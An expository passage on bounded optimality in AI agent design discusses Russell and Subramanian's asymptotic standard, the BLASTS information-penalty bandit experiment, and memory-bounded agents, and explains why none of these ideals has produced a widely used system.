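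The best program for a given computer is hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million programs. One of them plays the best tournament chess possible on that computer, but the definition of bounded optimality does not help anyone find it. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design, points out that designing the optimal agent is usually itself intractable. The computation has moved from the agent to its designer. Das also notes that the definition depends on which problems the agent should expect, and there is no obvious way to choose them. AIXI has much the same difficulty because it depends on its prior.

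### The difficulty of leaving out the machine

Changing a computer's speed can change which program is best for it (see the table). A theory of intelligence should be more general, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any other program does on the original machine. The same k must work against every rival program.

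This makes some general results possible. For example, an agent that does not know its deadline can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on, keeping the best answer. The total time is always less than four times what a program designed for the actual deadline would need, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

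But k can be any constant, so it can be as enormous as the constants in universal search. Levin search also meets the standard for problems that have a fastest algorithm and answers that are quick to check. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets it unless k were enormous, but how large is too large depends on the available machines.

Later theories avoid the problem by measuring something other than computing time. Arumugam and colleagues limit the information that passes from an agent's beliefs to its actions. Their agent maximises

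expected reward − λ × (information passed from beliefs to action),

where λ is the price of information. The amount of information does not depend on the machine, but neither does it measure computation. The framework assumes that the agent has already updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, which is often the most expensive step.

BLASTS, the algorithm of Arumugam and colleagues, can be run. In one test, the agent chose among three arms whose average rewards it estimated at −1, 0 and 1, with the same uncertainty about each. When the penalty for using information was small, BLASTS behaved like Thompson sampling, and when the penalty was moderate, it always chose the arm with the highest estimate. When the penalty was very large, it chose at random, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to the penalty being too large for the agent to use information. However, always choosing the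 third arm also uses no information in their sense, and it earns 1 on average, while choosing at random earns 0. The random choices probably appear because the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and stops after a fixed number of steps. If so, they come from a limit on computation that the formula does not include.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, limit memory instead. Their bounded agent has a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for choosing actions. This definition covers practical agents such as the deep Q-network and MuZero. Because it sets no limit on the time each update takes, it also covers a program that needs a thousand years for each move. Abel and colleagues use this definition to specify what it means for an agent to stop learning, not to design a better agent.

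These ideals have therefore produced methods that run on small problems, but no widely used system. Russell and Subramanian did anticipate later practice in expecting the details of bounded-optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and learning to play a large part in discovering them. Training a neural network comes close to this, since it searches for the weights that perform best in a network small enough to run. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, let alone the best program for the machine, and its developers did not need the theory of bounded optimality to invent it.
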